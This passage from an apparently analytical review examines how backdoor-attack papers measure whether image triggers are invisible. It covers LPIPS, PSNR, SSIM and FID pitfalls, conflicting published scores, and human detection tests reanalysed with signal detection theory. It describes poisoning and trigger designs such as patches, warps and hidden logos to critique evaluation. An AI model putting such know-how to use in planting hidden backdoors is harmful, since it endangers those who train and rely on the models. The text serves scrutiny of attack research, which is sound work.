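The choice of network matters because distances from different networks are not on a common scale. The official software, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, uses AlexNet by default and recommends it for scoring images, and it suggests VGG for training other networks. But *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2020) describes the VGG version as the default. The software also has two releases of the weights and an option to turn the weights off. According to its documentation, researchers should state which version they used, and an LPIPS score without that information is hard to compare with any other.

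The LPIPS software expects pixel values from −1 to 1. If a researcher supplies values from 0 to 1, black becomes mid-grey and every difference between the images is halved, which usually lowers the score. The program may not give an error, because these values are also within the expected range. Lightning AI's version has a setting for 0-to-1 input, but it is off by default. *FreeTimeGS++* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reconstructing moving scenes from video, recomputed its LPIPS scores under a single convention for this reason. It used the 0-to-1 range, so its scores are consistent with one another but not with scores from the official settings.

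Image size changes what the network can compare. On a 224×224 image, AlexNet's first layer has 55×55 positions and its last three have 13×13. On a 32×32 image, the first layer has only 7×7 positions and the last three have one each, so those three layers compare the two images as wholes. Enlarging the images first gives more positions but also smooths edges and changes the features, so the score will differ. Large images can also be a problem, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights on 64×64 squares. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) dealt with this by cutting each image into 64×64 tiles and averaging their scores. Many researchers instead run the whole image through the network.

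### Why a patch can score well

In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors in networks that output an image instead of a class, such as networks that remove noise or enlarge small images. They compared seven kinds of trigger using LPIPS with VGG, which they considered closer to human vision than pixel-based measures. The patch trigger was a 16×16 square in the top left corner of a 128×128 image. The table gives the average LPIPS on four sets of test images.

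| Trigger | CSet8 | Set14 | ImageNet | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 | 0.0051 |
| Colour shift | 0.0087 | 0.0257 | 0.0229 | 0.0198 |
| Blended picture | 0.0328 | 0.0107 | 0.0181 | 0.0202 |
| Reflection | 0.0134 | 0.0327 | 0.0427 | 0.0294 |
| Optimised noise | 0.0317 | 0.0342 | 0.0413 | 0.0280 |
| Instagram filter | 0.0195 | 0.0381 | 0.0458 | 0.0316 |
| Random noise | 0.0568 | 0.0506 | 0.0714 | 0.0785 |

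The patch has the lowest LPIPS score on all four collections, and random noise scores 8 to 18 times as high. Jiang and colleagues therefore called the patch the stealthiest trigger by this metric. They suggested that LPIPS may be less sensitive to "local, meaningless perturbations".

LPIPS averages squared distances over all positions in a layer, so a strong local change can have little effect on the score. In the first VGG layer that LPIPS uses, each feature depends on a 5×5 area of the image, so the corner patch affects 18 × 18 = 324 of the 16,384 positions, or 2%. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 at each of these positions and 0 everywhere else. The layer's average is then about 0.01. A faint change across the whole picture that produced a squared distance of 0.02 at every position would score twice as high, even though the patch produces a squared distance 25 times as large where it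 occurs. Viewers don't average over the picture in this way, and one odd square in a corner is enough to show them that the image has been altered.

Deeper layers dilute the patch less. Each position in them depends on a larger area of the image, so the patch affects a larger share of positions, although it makes up a smaller part of each position's input. The "meaningless" part of the explanation is harder to assess. A network trained to recognise objects might respond weakly to a square that resembles no object, but Jiang and colleagues offered this only as a possibility.

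LPIPS can also be high for patch triggers. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports high LPIPS for the *BadNets* trigger and describes it as visually obvious. The two results can both be correct, because averaging reduces a patch's effect on the score less when the patch covers more of the image, and the score also depends on the choice of network.

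### Changes that mislead the metric

LPIPS can also be too high. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 examples from Zhang and colleagues' collection in which all the viewers had agreed on which of two versions was closer to the original. They found that small, unnoticeable changes to the closer version could make a metric rank it as the more distant one. Every metric they tested had this weakness, including LPIPS, SSIM and several newer learned metrics.

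LPIPS relies on a neural network, and such networks are known to respond very differently to an image after a change that people can't see. *E-LPIPS* (2019) is meant to reduce this problem by averaging LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the two images. Researchers optimise some backdoor triggers to disturb a network's features, so a high LPIPS for one of these triggers may reflect its effect on the network more than its visibility to people.

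### Other measures in backdoor papers

Attack papers often use less common measures as well. FSIM, the feature similarity index, compares edges and other sharp details in the two images and gives more weight to places where these are pronounced. A perceptual hash reduces each image to a short code that is designed to stay nearly the same when the image is resized or recompressed. The distance between two images is the number of places where their codes differ. A small patch may hardly change the code. Tajalli and colleagues include a perceptual hash in their comparison, along with SAM, which usually stands for spectral angle mapper. The spectral angle treats a pixel's red, green and blue values as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows in the two images. Halving all three values leaves the angle at 0, so an image can become much darker without changing this measure.

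*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an SSIM of 0.976, a PSNR of 41.1 dB, an LPIPS of 0.0046, an FSIM of 0.975 and an FID of 13.3 for a trigger designed to do well on SSIM, PSNR and a feature distance similar to LPIPS. The good SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS scores partly reflect that design, so they are weaker evidence that the trigger is hard to see.

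Unlike the other metrics, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It runs every image through the Inception network, summarises each set's features by their averages and how they vary together, and measures how far apart the two summaries are. An auditor could use it without the originals, given enough clean images from the same source. However, FID does not depend on which changed image belongs to which original. If someone shuffled a folder of photographs, the FID between the old folder and the new one would be 0, even if no photograph matched the one it replaced.

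A low FID cannot show that any one image looks unchanged, and FID can rank triggers quite differently from LPIPS. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares eight triggers. One, called CTRL, had the lowest LPIPS, 0.0006, but only the fifth-lowest FID, 71.1. An Instagram filter had an LPIPS about 75 times as high, but its FID was 36.1, roughly half that of CTRL.

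## What scores do known triggers get, and why do they differ between papers?

Published PSNRs for backdoor triggers range from about 10 to 41 dB, and triggers with the same name can have quite different scores in different papers. How informative a score is depends partly on whether the researchers used the metric to make the trigger or only to measure the finished one.

### Three uses of a metric

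Some researchers design a trigger first and score it afterwards, which is a real test of similarity because the trigger could score badly. For example, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which plants backdoors in models that handle both images and text, lists PSNR under the heading "Trigger Imperceptibility" and treats a higher value as meaning a less visible trigger.

Other papers set a minimum score in advance. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*, Yue, Lv and colleagues (2023) used a trigger that spreads a faint ripple over the whole picture. They strengthened it until SSIM had almost fallen to 0.9, a value they took to indicate good stealth. The trigger's average SSIM was 0.9024 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. The paper cites this score as evidence that the trigger is "well-hidden", but the procedure guaranteed a result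 just above 0.9.

A metric can also be used in an optimisation, where a program searches for an effective trigger and the metric is used to penalise distortion. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method for a trigger that shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, penalising any shift whose average PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS missed a set limit. The paper's sample pictures look less realistic without the limits, so the limits helped somewhat. However, the penalty is zero for any shift within the limits, so it does not push the search to reduce distortion further, and the search may settle on a change whose visibility the metrics underestimate. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that a trigger is hard to see if the metric was not used to make it.

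### Ten attacks measured in one study

Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks on four image datasets using the same metrics. The table gives their average scores for seven triggers on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs that they reduced to 80×80 pixels. They computed LPIPS with AlexNet, and L∞ is on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Trigger | What it does to the picture | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | L∞ |
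|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Leaves fewer shades of colour | 40.6 dB | 0.983 | 0.0019 | 0.020 |
| WaNet | Warps it slightly | 33.3 dB | 0.981 | 0.0140 | 0.190 |
| Grond | Adds faint noise | 31.6 dB | 0.882 | 0.0482 | 0.035 |
| BadNets | Adds a small patch | 26.0 dB | 0.981 | 0.0152 | 0.879 |
| Blend | Lays a second picture over it | 20.0 dB | 0.697 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Narcissus | Adds strong noise | 15.0 dB | 0.615 | 0.428 | 0.188 |
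| DFST | Restyles it, as a filter does | 13.5 dB | 0.692 | 0.335 | 0.532 |

The Narcissus row is for triggered images, because that attack uses a weaker version of its noise in training.

BppAttack has the best score on every metric, and Narcissus and DFST have the worst PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The metrics rank the other triggers less consistently. The patch has by far the worst L∞, but its SSIM equals the warp's and its LPIPS is only slightly higher. The patch's PSNR is 5.6 dB worse than that of Grond's faint noise, but its SSIM and LPIPS are better. Across all ten image metrics in the study, the average rank correlation between two metrics on the same collection was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. That average includes MSE and PSNR, whose rankings match almost by definition.

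On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64×64 photographs, the patch and the warp also have nearly the same PSNR, at 26.5 and 26.6 dB. Their LPIPS scores are 0.042 and 0.040, and the patch has the better SSIM. A reader could not tell from these scores alone which trigger is a square stuck on the picture.

The warp's PSNR ranges from 26.6 to 33.3 dB across the four collections, whereas BppAttack's stays between 40.5 and 40.6 dB. This may partly be because a warp moves existing content. It changes pixel values a lot in images full of edges and hardly at all in smooth ones, so its PSNR depends on the images. A trigger may therefore not have one characteristic PSNR, even within a single study.

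### No agreed threshold

Researchers have not agreed on a score above which a trigger counts as invisible, and the cutoffs they use are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues described a ripple trigger with a PSNR of 24.1 dB on CIFAR-10 as well hidden. Tajalli and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, measured 25.8 dB for the plain patch, whose SSIM of 0.956 is also well above the limit of 0.9. An older, soft-striped trigger scored 25.1 dB in Yue and colleagues' comparison. Under a 24 dB cutoff, the patch and the stripes would also count as hidden.

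*IU* sets a higher limit, usually 30 dB, after noting that most other invisible attacks have PSNRs between 26 and 34 dB. But that range describes published attacks, and it doesn't show that people fail to see triggers within it. One of the three papers cited for the range, *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, reports 41.1 dB, which is well outside it. *IU* also calls an older trigger at about 19 dB "visibly intrusive" and its own at 28 dB "minimally visible", based on sample pictures and not on a test with viewers. It includes enlarged copies of the pictures because a trigger can seem invisible when the picture is small.

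Using SSIM or LPIPS instead does not help in this case. The intrusive trigger had an SSIM of 0.824 and an LPIPS of 0.297. The minimally visible one, with a measured PSNR of 28.7 dB, scored worse on both, at 0.785 and 0.319. Any cutoff on either metric that rejected the intrusive trigger would also reject the minimally visible one.

The patch can score well above 26 dB. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) compares six triggers and describes the patch as easy to distinguish from the clean image and the *WaNet* warp as imperceptible. But on ImageNet photographs the patch had a PSNR of 32.1 dB and the warp 28.0 dB, so a PSNR threshold that accepted the warp would also accept the patch.

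Those two figures cannot be exactly right, because an average PSNR can never be lower than the PSNR computed from the average mean squared error. The mean squared errors in the same table convert to 33.1 dB for the patch and 29.3 dB for the warp, so the patch still has the higher PSNR.

Chen's own trigger had the highest PSNR on all three collections in the paper, partly because the program that made it minimised squared pixel error, which determines PSNR. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, the patch scored better on SSIM (0.999 against 0.973) and on LPIPS. *SATBA* (2023), which proposes another trigger meant to be invisible, also reports that the patch scored better than its own trigger on SSIM and LPIPS in some comparisons.

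### Why scores differ between papers

Different papers sometimes report similar scores. Chen measured 25.11 dB for the soft stripes on CIFAR-10, and Yue and colleagues measured 25.12 dB. For FTrojan, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, *Poison Ink* (2021) reports 41.1 dB, and *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* reports more than 40 dB.

A blended trigger's scores vary more. Its PSNR on CIFAR-10 is 19.2 dB in Yue and colleagues' paper, 21.0 dB in Tajalli and colleagues' and 22.5 dB in Chen's. One likely reason is that researchers can choose how strongly to lay the second picture over the first, so "Blend" names a type of trigger rather than one fixed change. Papers can also disagree about whether a score is good or bad. *Exploring Dynamic Properties* describes the patch as having a low SSIM, but Tajalli and colleagues' averages for it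 are all above 0.95.

#### Image size

DFBA, one of the ten attacks in Tajalli and colleagues' study, uses a patch of fixed size, regardless of image size. Its PSNR was 25.3 dB on 32×32 images, 31.3 dB on 64×64 images and 33.1 dB on 80×80 images. The total pixel change (L1) stayed at about 13.5, so PSNR rose only because the same error was averaged over more pixels.

The *BadNets* patch in the same study grew with the image, and its PSNR stayed between 25.6 and 26.5 dB. Moving to larger images can therefore raise a trigger's PSNR by nearly 8 dB or leave it about the same, depending on how the researchers scale the patch. The higher score partly reflects a real difference, because a fixed-size patch takes up less of a larger image and would look smaller if a viewer saw both images at the same size, but the patch still contrasts as strongly with the pixels around it.

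#### The size at which the metric runs

Researchers sometimes resize the images before scoring them. Nguyen and Tran computed PSNR and LPIPS for their sample warps at 224×224 pixels, although their classifiers took images between 28 and 64 pixels wide.

Enlarging the clean and triggered images in the same way may not change PSNR much, because it mostly repeats or smooths the existing differences between them. Enlargement affects SSIM and LPIPS more, because each SSIM window and each position in AlexNet's layers covers a much smaller share of the enlarged image. Scores for enlarged images should not go in the same column as scores for images at their original size.

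#### Poisoned or triggered images

Some attacks use a weaker trigger in the training set than at test time. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus noise had a PSNR of 24.2 dB in poisoned training images and 14.9 dB in triggered test images. The gap arises because the noise is three times as strong in the test images (an L∞ distance of 0.188, compared with 0.063), and tripling every pixel difference lowers PSNR by 9.5 dB. Adap-Patch, an attack that uses several patches, shows a similar drop in PSNR, from 28.7 to 18.2 dB.

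Papers measure different kinds of images. Chen took 1,000 images from the poisoned dataset, while *TrojanMaxxing* compares triggered images with clean ones. The choice doesn't affect the score if both kinds of image carry the same trigger, but for Narcissus it changes the score by more than most of the gaps between competing attacks.

#### The implementation

LPIPS scores differ the most between implementations. Chen measured a PSNR of 25.4 dB for a *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, and Tajalli et al. measured 25.8 dB. But Chen's LPIPS was 0.0349, about eight times the 0.0044 that Tajalli et al. reported. Chen computed LPIPS with VGG features and Tajalli et al. used AlexNet, which probably explains much of the gap, although other settings may have differed too.

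The warp shows the same pattern. Chen reported an LPIPS of 0.0261 for it, while Tajalli and colleagues reported 0.0043 and *Poison Ink* reported 0.0042. The SSIM scores in the three papers were almost the same, at 0.975, 0.978 and 0.982, so Chen's warp was probably not six times as strong.

The two sets of LPIPS scores also don't differ by a constant factor. Chen's scores are about eight times as high as Tajalli and colleagues' for the patch and six times as high for the warp, but only twice as high for the blended trigger. Comparing Chen's score for the patch (0.035) with Tajalli and colleagues' score for the blended trigger (0.048) would make the two triggers look fairly close, but within either study the blended trigger scores at least about three times as high as the patch.

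#### Averaging

A published score is usually an average over many images. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) states that it computes PSNR and SSIM for each image and takes the mean. Averaging the squared error instead can change which of two methods seems closer to the originals, as it did for FGSM and SmoothFool.

The traffic signs are another example, with PSNR and mean squared error ranking the two triggers differently. Chen's own trigger is closer to the originals by PSNR, at 31.8 dB against 28.4 dB for the patch, but the patch is closer by mean squared error, at 94 against 99 on the 0-to-255 scale. The patch's error converts to 28.4 dB, which matches its PSNR. The error of Chen's trigger converts to 28.2 dB, which is 3.6 dB below its average PSNR, so it must have varied a lot between images.

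An average can also hide the images that a viewer would be most likely to notice. If half the images in a set had an SSIM of 0.99 and the other half 0.81, the average would be 0.90, and the set would meet a limit like the one Yue and colleagues used. An auditor looking through the folder might become suspicious after seeing just one of the low-scoring images, so the lowest score in the set, or the score that 95% of the images exceed, would be more useful than the mean.

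### Less distortion, weaker attack

A fainter trigger is generally harder for a model to learn, so researchers often accept a lower attack success rate (ASR) for a better similarity score. *IU* measured this trade-off on ImageNet, with a separate trigger for each of 1,000 classes. Its main version links the triggers of similar classes so they reinforce one another in training. Its ASR was 93.1% with a PSNR limit of 26 dB, 91.3% at 30 dB, and 82.0% at 34 dB. Going from 26 to 34 dB reduces the mean squared error to about a sixth.

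Without the links, the same PSNR limits reduced the ASR much more, to 83.9% at 26 dB, 15.1% at 30 dB and 1.1% at 34 dB. (The table's caption gives a poisoning rate of 0.062%, but the correct rate is probably 0.62%, which the paper gives elsewhere for the same 91.3% result.) Triggers with the same PSNR can therefore have very different ASRs, even within one paper.

Yue and colleagues tried their ripple at three strengths and concluded that stronger triggers work better, but their results only partly support this. The ASR rose from 87.8% to 95.6% as PSNR fell from 25.0 to 24.1 dB, then dropped to 91.6% at 23.2 dB. Differences of this size could be due to chance. When Tajalli and colleagues trained a model with the *WaNet* warp five times, changing only the random seed, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. A trade-off curve with one training run per point may therefore show random variation as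 much as the effect of distortion.

Across different kinds of attack, Tajalli and colleagues found almost no trade-off between image distortion and success. BppAttack and DFBA changed the images least and could still reach an ASR close to 100%. Both require more access than adding poisoned images to a dataset. In BppAttack the attacker controls the training, and in DFBA the attacker edits the trained model. This extra access may compensate for a faint trigger, so comparing the PSNR of such an attack with that of ordinary data poisoning would be misleading without mentioning the difference in access.

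To show that an attack is hard to see, researchers need a trigger with both a small effect on the image and a high ASR. An empty trigger, which leaves every pixel unchanged, would get an infinite PSNR, an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0, but it would not activate a backdoor. The unlinked triggers in *IU* at 34 dB come close to this case.

Image scores cannot show whether an attack works, because they depend on the trigger and the photographs, not on what the model learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack has a high PSNR of 40.6 dB whether 5% or 0.3% of the training images are poisoned, but Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.4% at 5% and 4.7% at 0.3%. *Poison Ink* reports a PSNR of 32.2 dB but an ASR of only 26.1% for the warp, and attributes the low ASR to the warp's fragility when images are transformed.

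Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting distortion and attack success together. Both numbers have to come from the same version of the trigger. The 91.3% attack success rate in *IU* was measured with the 30 dB limit, so quoting it next to a PSNR of 34 dB would describe an attack that wasn't tested.

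## How do attack papers test their triggers on people?

Computing similarity scores doesn't require anyone to look at the images, so some papers that propose a trigger add a small test in which people look for it. Nguyen and Tran ran one in 2021 for their trigger, a slight warp they called "imperceptible by even sharp-eyed people", and several later papers modeled their tests on it.

### The WaNet test

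Nguyen and Tran picked 25 photographs at random from GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. For each of five triggers, they mixed the 25 originals with 25 triggered versions, which gave five sets of 50 images. They told participants how the attack works and what its images look like, then asked whether each image was genuine. Forty people each judged every image once, giving 2,000 answers per trigger.

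The paper reports the share of wrong answers, which it calls the success fooling rate. A viewer can be wrong by missing a triggered image or by flagging a clean one. Because half of each set was clean, the overall rate is the average of the rates for these two errors.

| Trigger | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
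| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Soft stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp's overall fooling rate was more than three and a half times that of the next best trigger, but people still caught 61.4% of the warped signs, so "imperceptible" seems too strong. The two examples they spotted most often were a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Nguyen and Tran point out that real signs can look like this, but few in GTSRB do. A viewer who knew how signs in the dataset normally look could therefore find some warps without the original. The originals were also in the set, so an attentive viewer might have compared two versions of the same sign.

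Random guessing gives an overall error rate of 50%, but guessers don't necessarily miss half of the triggered images. Someone who cannot see the warp and flags 17.4% of the images at random will miss 82.6% of the triggered images and wrongly flag 17.4% of the clean ones, which averages to 50%. The viewers' overall error rate was 28%. Nguyen and Tran instead compare the 50% with the viewers' 38.6% miss rate on triggered images, which they describe as not far from random selection. That miss rate is less than half the random flagger's 82.6%.

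### Separating eyesight from caution

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of image from their readiness to flag one. It assumes that some images seem more suspicious than others, and that triggered images seem more suspicious on average than clean ones. The viewer flags every image whose apparent suspiciousness exceeds a personal cutoff.

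Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Under the usual assumption that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If people flag triggered and clean images equally often, d′ is 0.

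Response bias is the viewer's general readiness to flag. A common measure of it is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Response bias is 0 for a viewer who misses triggered images at the same rate as they flag clean ones, positive for a viewer who is reluctant to flag images, and negative for one who flags them readily.

For the warp, z(0.614) is 0.29 and z(0.174) is −0.94, so d′ is 1.23 and c is 0.32. The patch has a d′ of 2.9, the reflection 3.1, the blended picture 3.5 and the stripes 3.9. The warp was much harder to see than the other triggers, but people still detected it better than chance. With a d′ of 1.2 and no bias, a person would classify about 73% of the images correctly.

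If the same viewers, with a d′ of 1.23, had been more cautious and flagged only 5% of the clean signs, they would have missed 66% of the warped ones. If they had flagged half of the clean signs, they would have missed only 11%. The fooling rate on triggered images can therefore range from excellent to poor for the attacker, even when viewers' ability to see the trigger stays the same.

Bias also explains why the patch and the reflection have nearly the same overall rate but different errors. People rarely missed the reflection, but they flagged 13.1% of the clean images in its set, perhaps because ordinary photographs of signs contain real glare.

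These values of d′ come from the pooled answers of 40 people. If people have different cutoffs, pooling usually gives a lower d′ than the average person has, so the average person's d′ for the warp may have been slightly above 1.2. Values above 3 are unstable because a handful of extra mistakes in 1,000 answers can shift them noticeably, so we can't conclude from these data that the stripes were easier to see than the blended picture.

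### Other teams' tests

Wang and colleagues, who use visible objects that suit the scene as triggers, retested three of these or similar triggers and added others. They also tested 40 people and explained the features of the attacks to them beforehand. Each person judged 10 manipulated and 10 clean images per attack, for a total of 800 answers per attack. The d′ values in the table were calculated from the published rates.

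| Trigger | Manipulated images missed | Clean images flagged | All answers wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stripes | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.6 |
| Blended picture | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 4.2 |
| BppAttack (fewer shades) | 13.8% | 29.0% | 21.4% | 1.6 |
| SSBA (faint pattern, different in each image) | 33.8% | 34.8% | 34.3% | 0.8 |
| Warp | 42.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% | 0.8 |
| Inserted dog harness | 58.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% | −0.1 |

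Wang and colleagues also found that the stripes and the blended picture were easy to see and the warp was much harder. This supports the earlier result, because they had no reason to favor a rival's trigger. The warp's d′ was even lower than in the original test, possibly because they used photographs of dogs and food, which have fewer perfect circles and straight edges than traffic signs.

SSBA and the warp have the same d′, although people missed 33.8% of the SSBA images and 42.3% of the warped ones. Viewers of the SSBA images simply flagged more of everything. BppAttack's result is more surprising. It had the best score on every metric in Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, and its creators had called the warp perceptible, yet these viewers found BppAttack easier to spot than the warp. (The two studies may have reduced the colours by different amounts.)

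The last row comes from a different task. To test their own trigger, Wang and colleagues mixed 10 photographs of dogs that really wore a harness with 10 into which a program had inserted one, instead of mixing edited photographs with ordinary ones. Viewers could not tell which harnesses were fake, so the insertions looked natural. But the test did not measure whether people would notice a harness, and anyone who knew it was the trigger could have flagged all 20 images. The 51.3% and the warp's 35.4% therefore support different claims, although they are in the same column.

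The viewers also judged only the pictures, not their labels. In the training set, a dog of another breed with an inserted harness would be labeled "Maltese dog", which could expose the image as poisoned even if the harness looked natural.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on self-supervised learning, report that their trigger had an overall fooling rate of 49.5%, against 4.9% for a patch placed at random. They used 50 ImageNet photographs and 50 triggered versions per attack. People missed 50.6% of the images with the new trigger and flagged 48.4% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of almost 0. The d′ was 3.4 for the patch, 2.4 for an Instagram filter, 1.3 for SSBA and 1.1 for CTRL, a faint pattern.

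Only five people took part. Each judged 50 images of each kind, so every rate is based on 250 answers and should be a multiple of 0.4%. The 50.6% rate and the patch's 7.4% false-alarm rate are not, so at least two of the 16 published rates cannot be exactly right, though the errors are probably small.

Other choices in this study may have helped the new trigger. Zhang and colleagues briefed the participants on "backdoor triggers and baseline methods", so they described the rival triggers, but they don't mention describing their own. They reviewed unusual answers by hand and questioned the participants again to check their understanding of the task. They also left out the warp, the strongest trigger in the earlier human test, although they included it in their tables of similarity scores. Their reported PSNR of 41.1 dB comes from 32×32 images, not from the ImageNet photographs that the participants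 judged.

The paper acknowledges that people can still detect slight colour changes in some of its images. This is compatible with a d′ near 0, because people who can see a colour change next to the original may miss it when they see the altered image alone.

### Picking the manipulated image

In some tests, viewers choose one image from a group instead of judging each image separately. This largely removes the problem of caution, because everyone has to choose exactly one, but it changes the fooling rate expected from guessing.

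*Megatron* (2024), which describes a clean-label attack, tested whether volunteers could pick out the malicious image when a clean image and its poisoned version were shown in shuffled positions. For about half of the poisoned images, fewer than 48% of the choices were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Volunteers therefore did little better or worse than guessing on a typical image, but most people may still have been able to identify a minority of the images.

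Someone can also see that two images differ without knowing which is the original. *Megatron* partly covers this case with another test, where volunteers rated how similar each pair looked, from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"). More than half of the poisoned images averaged above 4.9, which is only possible if more than nine in ten viewers gave the pair a 5.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (February 2026) tested 20 viewers, each of whom looked at 200 groups of five images from each of three datasets. The viewers did no better than guessing. They chose wrongly in 80.8% of groups for small CIFAR-10 images, 80.4% for ImageNet photographs and 79.5% for cars, an average of 80.2%.

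A person who picks at random from five images is wrong 80% of the time, so the fooling rate expected by chance is 80%. In a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, chance is 50%. The 80.2% in this study and the 49.5% reported by Zhang and colleagues therefore both mean that people could not find the manipulated images. With groups of five, a fooling rate of 50% would mean that people were right half the time, far more often than the 20% expected from guessing.

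The next table gives the fooling rate at a single sensitivity, the d′ of 1.2 that viewers had for warped traffic signs, assuming that viewers have no bias and judge each image independently.

| Task | Fooling rate from guessing | Fooling rate at d′ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this image genuine? (half are) | 50% | 27% |
| Which of these two is manipulated? | 50% | 20% |
| Which of these five is manipulated? | 80% | 44% |

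A researcher could raise the warp's fooling rate from 27% to 44% just by switching to groups of five. Even the two tasks with the same chance level give different rates, because a viewer shown a pair can compare the two images.

The 2026 test is precise for its kind. The published rates are consistent with 4,000 answers per dataset, one per person per group, and even a d′ of 0.25 would have lowered the fooling rate to about 74%. Its main weakness is that the researchers tested only their own trigger. Participants may well have become bored after hundreds of groups, and clicking at random also produces a fooling rate of 80%. If the same people had easily found a patch, readers would know that they were trying. The paper prints five of the groups, with the answers in an appendix, so readers can try the task.

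### Acting as a dataset curator

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave viewers a more realistic task. Their attack has no trigger. It hides a company logo in training images, for instance on a backpack, so that an image generator trained on them adds the logo to its own pictures. The researchers asked viewers to imagine they were preparing a training dataset, and warned them that some of the images had been manipulated. The viewers saw 25 poisoned and 25 original images in mixed order, one at a time and with the accompanying text, and accepted or rejected each one.

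People rejected few of the blended logos as manipulated, but they easily caught logos of similar size that the researchers had pasted at random places. This shows that they were paying attention and could recognise a crude edit. On one of the two datasets, the blended logos had an average PSNR of 24.8 dB, about 4 dB higher than the pasted ones but still below the scores of many plain patches.

Jang and colleagues preferred complicated pictures, where a logo is easier to hide, and dropped those in which the insertion repeatedly failed. An attacker could choose images the same way, so this is a fair test of the attack, but it does not show that a logo would go unnoticed on a plain background such as a snowfield. The published rejection rate also counts only images that viewers marked as manipulated. If a viewer noticed a smudge and rejected the image for "bad quality", the attack still counted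 as undetected, even though a real curator would have discarded the image.

### How precise the results are

A test with thousands of answers can still be imprecise, because the answers come from a few people looking at a few images. One sharp-eyed participant affects 25 answers about warped signs, and one badly warped sign affects 40. None of the yes-or-no studies reports an uncertainty interval that accounts for these repeated participants and images.

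A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that 10% of the variance in the answers comes from differences between viewers and another 10% from differences between images. The standard error of a detection rate p is then

√[p(1 − p) × (0.1/V + 0.1/I + 0.8/VI)],

where V is the number of viewers and I the number of manipulated images. For the warped signs, with 40 viewers and 25 images, the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points. It would be 3 points if all 1,000 answers were independent. Wang and colleagues had as many viewers but only 10 manipulated images per attack, so for a rate near 50% their margin is about 12 points. With the five viewers of Zhang and colleagues it is about 16.

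This doesn't undermine the main finding about the warp, because people flagged warped signs 44 percentage points more often than clean ones. The claim that people detect a trigger no better than chance is less secure, because a small study can miss a real difference. Even if all the answers that Zhang and colleagues collected were independent, they would be compatible with a d′ of up to about 0.25.

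### Conditions that the authors choose

In each of the three tests that compare several attacks, the researchers' own trigger had the highest fooling rate. This is unsurprising, because a paper is less likely to include a test that its trigger lost, and the researchers also decide how strong to make the rival triggers, which images to use and what to tell the participants. Another team has confirmed that the warp is hard to see, but the other new triggers have no such retest in these papers. *Hide and Seek*, an independent study of 20 attacks, is better evidence for comparing triggers than these tests.

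Researchers also choose how large to show the images, which affects how easily people can see a trigger. On an ordinary desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, a 32×32 image shown at its original size is about 8 millimetres wide, so almost any small change would be hard to see. Enlarging the image may turn each pixel into a visible block, or it may blend the pixels and soften the faint grain that the viewer is supposed to find. Nguyen and Tran don't give the size at which they showed the signs.

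Half of the images in the yes-or-no tests carried a manipulation, and one in five did in the 2026 test. The share in real datasets is usually much smaller. At the detection and false-alarm rates from the traffic-sign test, viewers checking a folder with one triggered image in 100 would flag about 28 clean images for every triggered one they caught. People who expect few manipulated images might also want stronger evidence before flagging an image, and so miss more of the manipulated ones. A high detection rate in these tests therefore doesn't mean that someone checking a whole dataset would find the poisoned images.

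### Why the tests are still useful

These participants were harder to fool than ordinary users. They knew that some images carried a trigger, their only task was to search for one, and in most of the tests they had been told what triggers look like. A driver passing a traffic sign or an employee uploading a photograph has no such warning. If briefed viewers fail to find a trigger in a well-run test, people who are not looking for it will probably miss it too.

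A trigger that briefed viewers notice may still get past people who don't know to look for it. The viewers who caught 61.4% of the warped signs had been told to look for warping, and an unsuspecting person might think a slightly warped sign was a real one that had been bent. But briefed viewers are easier to fool than a dataset owner who has the original images and, after finding one poisoned image, can look for the same change in the rest.

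## Do the metrics predict which triggers people notice?

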